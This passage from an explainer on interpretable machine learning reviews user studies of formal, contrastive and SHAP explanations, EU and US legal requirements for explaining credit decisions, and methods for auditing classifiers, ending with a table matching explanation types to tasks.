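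*The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026) comes closest to testing the remedies proposed for formal explanations. Participants learned to classify invented flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For each kind, they read explanations of two examples and then classified six new cases without explanations. One group saw full explanations. The others saw explanations with some details removed, with some values grouped (such as "water or mud" for a plant's habitat), or with both changes.

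Grouping made people significantly more accurate, with or without removal. People who got both changes were also significantly faster than people who got full explanations. Removal alone had no significant effect on accuracy or speed, but only 15 people were tested with it. The changes didn't significantly affect people's confidence or how useful they found the explanations.

The evidence is modest. The paper reports 99 participants, although the four groups add up to 97, and the overall effect on accuracy was barely significant (p = 0.049).

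Grouping corresponds to replacing a feature's single value with a set of values, so the result is mildly encouraging for inflated explanations. Removal is closer to using constraints than to dropping irrelevant features. In the paper's example, a flower needs spiky leaves to have a scent, but the shortened explanation omits this condition because all the flowers considered have spiky leaves. An abductive explanation could omit it only if a constraint ruled out flowers without spiky leaves.

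### Spotting a wrong prediction

A formal explanation is just as valid for a wrong prediction as for a right one. If the linear loan classifier approves someone who will never repay, "permanent job, savings" still guarantees the approval. The explanation can reveal the mistake only if someone sees that these conditions shouldn't be enough. For example, a loan officer might object that the conditions guarantee a loan even to people who have missed payments.

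It is unclear how often people would notice. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two or eight features, and only some participants saw its weights. Both versions made the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so differences in behavior came from how the researchers presented the model.

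People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output. But they didn't follow its predictions more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without weights, even though doing so would have made their estimates more accurate.

Seeing the weights also made people worse at correcting a large mistake. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who saw the weights stayed closer to this price than those who didn't. A second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices gave the same result.

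The later experiments suggest that the weights distracted people from the odd apartment. When participants saw a note that its layout was unusual, the difference almost disappeared. In another experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments.

An abductive explanation contains less information than a full set of weights, so it might distract people less, but the word "guarantee" could lead them to think the prediction itself is certain to be correct. Both possibilities are untested. The experiments do support asking people for their own judgment first and flagging unusual inputs, and both measures work with any kind of explanation.

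### Asking why the outcome wasn't different

People often want to know why one thing happened and not another. Saribatur and colleagues cite Tim Miller's 2019 review of social science work on explanation for the view that people prefer simple, contrastive explanations to exhaustive ones. On this view, a refused applicant who asks "why?" usually means "why wasn't I approved?", and a good answer gives only the few facts that made the difference.

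Contrastive explanations are well suited to questions about the effect of a change, and they save people from having to work out the answer. In the experiment by Lage and colleagues on rule length, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer these questions than to work out a recommendation, and they got more of them wrong.

With more than two classes, however, a contrastive explanation may involve a change to a class the person didn't ask about. In the earlier grade classifier, a student with 5 on Q, 10 on X and 0 on both H and R scores 7.5, which earns a B. X alone is a contrastive explanation, because a low mark on X would change the grade. But X is already at its maximum, so changing it could only lower the grade. A student who wants to know why they didn't get an A needs an explanation that allows only changes leading to an A. A solver can provide this if it searches for an input that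 earns an A, rather than one that earns any grade except B.

Explanations also differ in whether they name the features that matter or give new values for them. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) compares two such kinds. The first lists feature values whose replacement changes the class, whatever the new values are. The second lists specific new values that change the class. The paper argues that the first kind suits people better because its explanations are shorter and fewer, though they don't always exist.

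This argument relies on people's general preference for short explanations, and it may not apply to someone who wants advice. An applicant who learns only that income was decisive still doesn't know how much they would need to earn.

### Contesting a decision and what the law requires

An applicant who wants to contest a refusal may look for errors in their file, and contrastive explanations show which corrections would change the decision. If the lender overlooked proof of income for the applicant refused by the loan tree, correcting that mistake alone won't change the decision, as shown earlier.

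SHAP values are less direct. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) studied what experts expect from explanations under EU data protection law. Participants found SHAP plots confusing, and two thought the plots could mislead. Some still considered them partly suitable for contesting a decision, because they show a customer where to ask further questions.

#### The European Union

The leading case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an explanation of such a decision must enable the person to understand and challenge it.

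Paragraph 66 of the judgment, as quoted by the German site datenschutz notizen, requires a concise and intelligible account of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. According to the legal site datenrecht's summary of the ruling, neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. So a lender couldn't comply just by publishing its classifier's weights.

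An abductive explanation may not be enough either, because it can leave out data that the lender used. The linear loan classifier gives points for an old account, but the account's age never appears in an explanation of its decisions. The safest reading is that the lender should also give the applicant a list of the data it used and a short description of how the points work.

Contrastive explanations fit the court's suggestion, in its press release, that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have led to a different result especially well (SmarterArticles, *The Hollow Explanation*, 2026). For a numerical feature, this requires the new values as well as the feature's name. The article also describes the EU's revised consumer credit directive, which applies from 20 November 2026 and gives consumers a right to an explanation whenever a credit assessment involves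 automated processing of their data, even if a person makes the final decision.

#### The United States

In the US, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles applicants who are refused credit to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. According to its official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to be helpful.

The commentary accepts several ways of choosing reasons when a lender uses a points system. One is to pick the features on which the applicant's points fall furthest below the average for all applicants. For a linear score with independent features, this method ranks features in the same order as the negative SHAP values.

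The applicant with 4.4 points just misses the loan because they have no permanent job and no savings. If each answer is "yes" half the time, they are 1.5 points below average for the job and 1 point below for savings. The abductive explanation contains the same two features. But an applicant who reads them as a list of reasons may think they need both a job and savings, when either would be enough. If the applicant also had a new account, that would fall below average too, and the lender could list it as a third reason even though it is irrelevant to the refusal.

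### Auditing a model

An auditor looks for faults in the classifier itself, such as reliance on gender or on an error in the data. Even specialists misread attribution charts, which seem suited to this task. Eleven data scientists at a large technology company each examined a model and dataset with six common problems, such as duplicate categories and badly filled-in missing values. They used either SHAP charts or charts from a type of model that adds up one curve per feature. On average, they found 2.5 of the six.

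In a follow-up survey of 197 people with machine learning experience, only 5.6% could accurately describe what the score axis meant in a chart explaining a single prediction, and more than half didn't understand it at all. People who saw SHAP charts made more mistakes reading them than people who saw the other kind. Some participants saw charts manipulated to show the least important features as the most important. This lowered their confidence in the model, but it didn't make them significantly more likely to voice suspicions or less willing to deploy it.

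Formal explanations could help auditors answer precise questions, such as whether changing gender alone would change a decision. But a single explanation that doesn't mention gender doesn't show that the classifier is free of gender bias, as in the earlier example of the lender that favors men.

Explanations of image predictions are hard to read when they are made of pixels, even if they are correct. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) instead use concepts such as "harbor" and "forest". They erase concepts from a network's internal representation of an image and look for minimal sets of concepts that preserve the prediction when all others are erased. For some pictures of ships, "harbor" alone was enough. An auditor can see at once that the network may be recognizing the surroundings instead of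 the ship.

They also combined the explanations of many images and found that a few short ones accounted for most of the images in a set. The result depends on how well the method identifies and erases each concept, so it gives a weaker guarantee than one about the original pixels.

### Choosing an explanation for a task

The experiments support only some of the choices below. The last column shows which ones rest on judgment.

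| Task | What to provide | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Predict similar cases when mistakes are costly | a rule, with the option to answer "I don't know" | Ribeiro and colleagues, for Anchors; judgment for abductive explanations |
| Predict every case, with no option to abstain | LIME, for data in tables | weak evidence from Hase and Bansal |
| Check a written rule against a case | the rule on screen, in familiar terms, even if it has ten lines | Lage and colleagues |
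| Spot a wrong prediction | a warning about unusual inputs, and a request for the person's own estimate first | Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues |
| Find out what to change | a contrastive explanation with new values, limited to the outcome the person wants | judgment |
| Contest a decision | the data used, plus contrastive explanations | judgment, guided by the EU ruling |
| Check whether a feature affected one decision | a formal test of whether the feature is relevant | follows from the definition; judgment on whether auditors find more faults |
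| Compare a person with a population | SHAP values, with the background distribution stated | follows from the definition; readers may need help with the charts |
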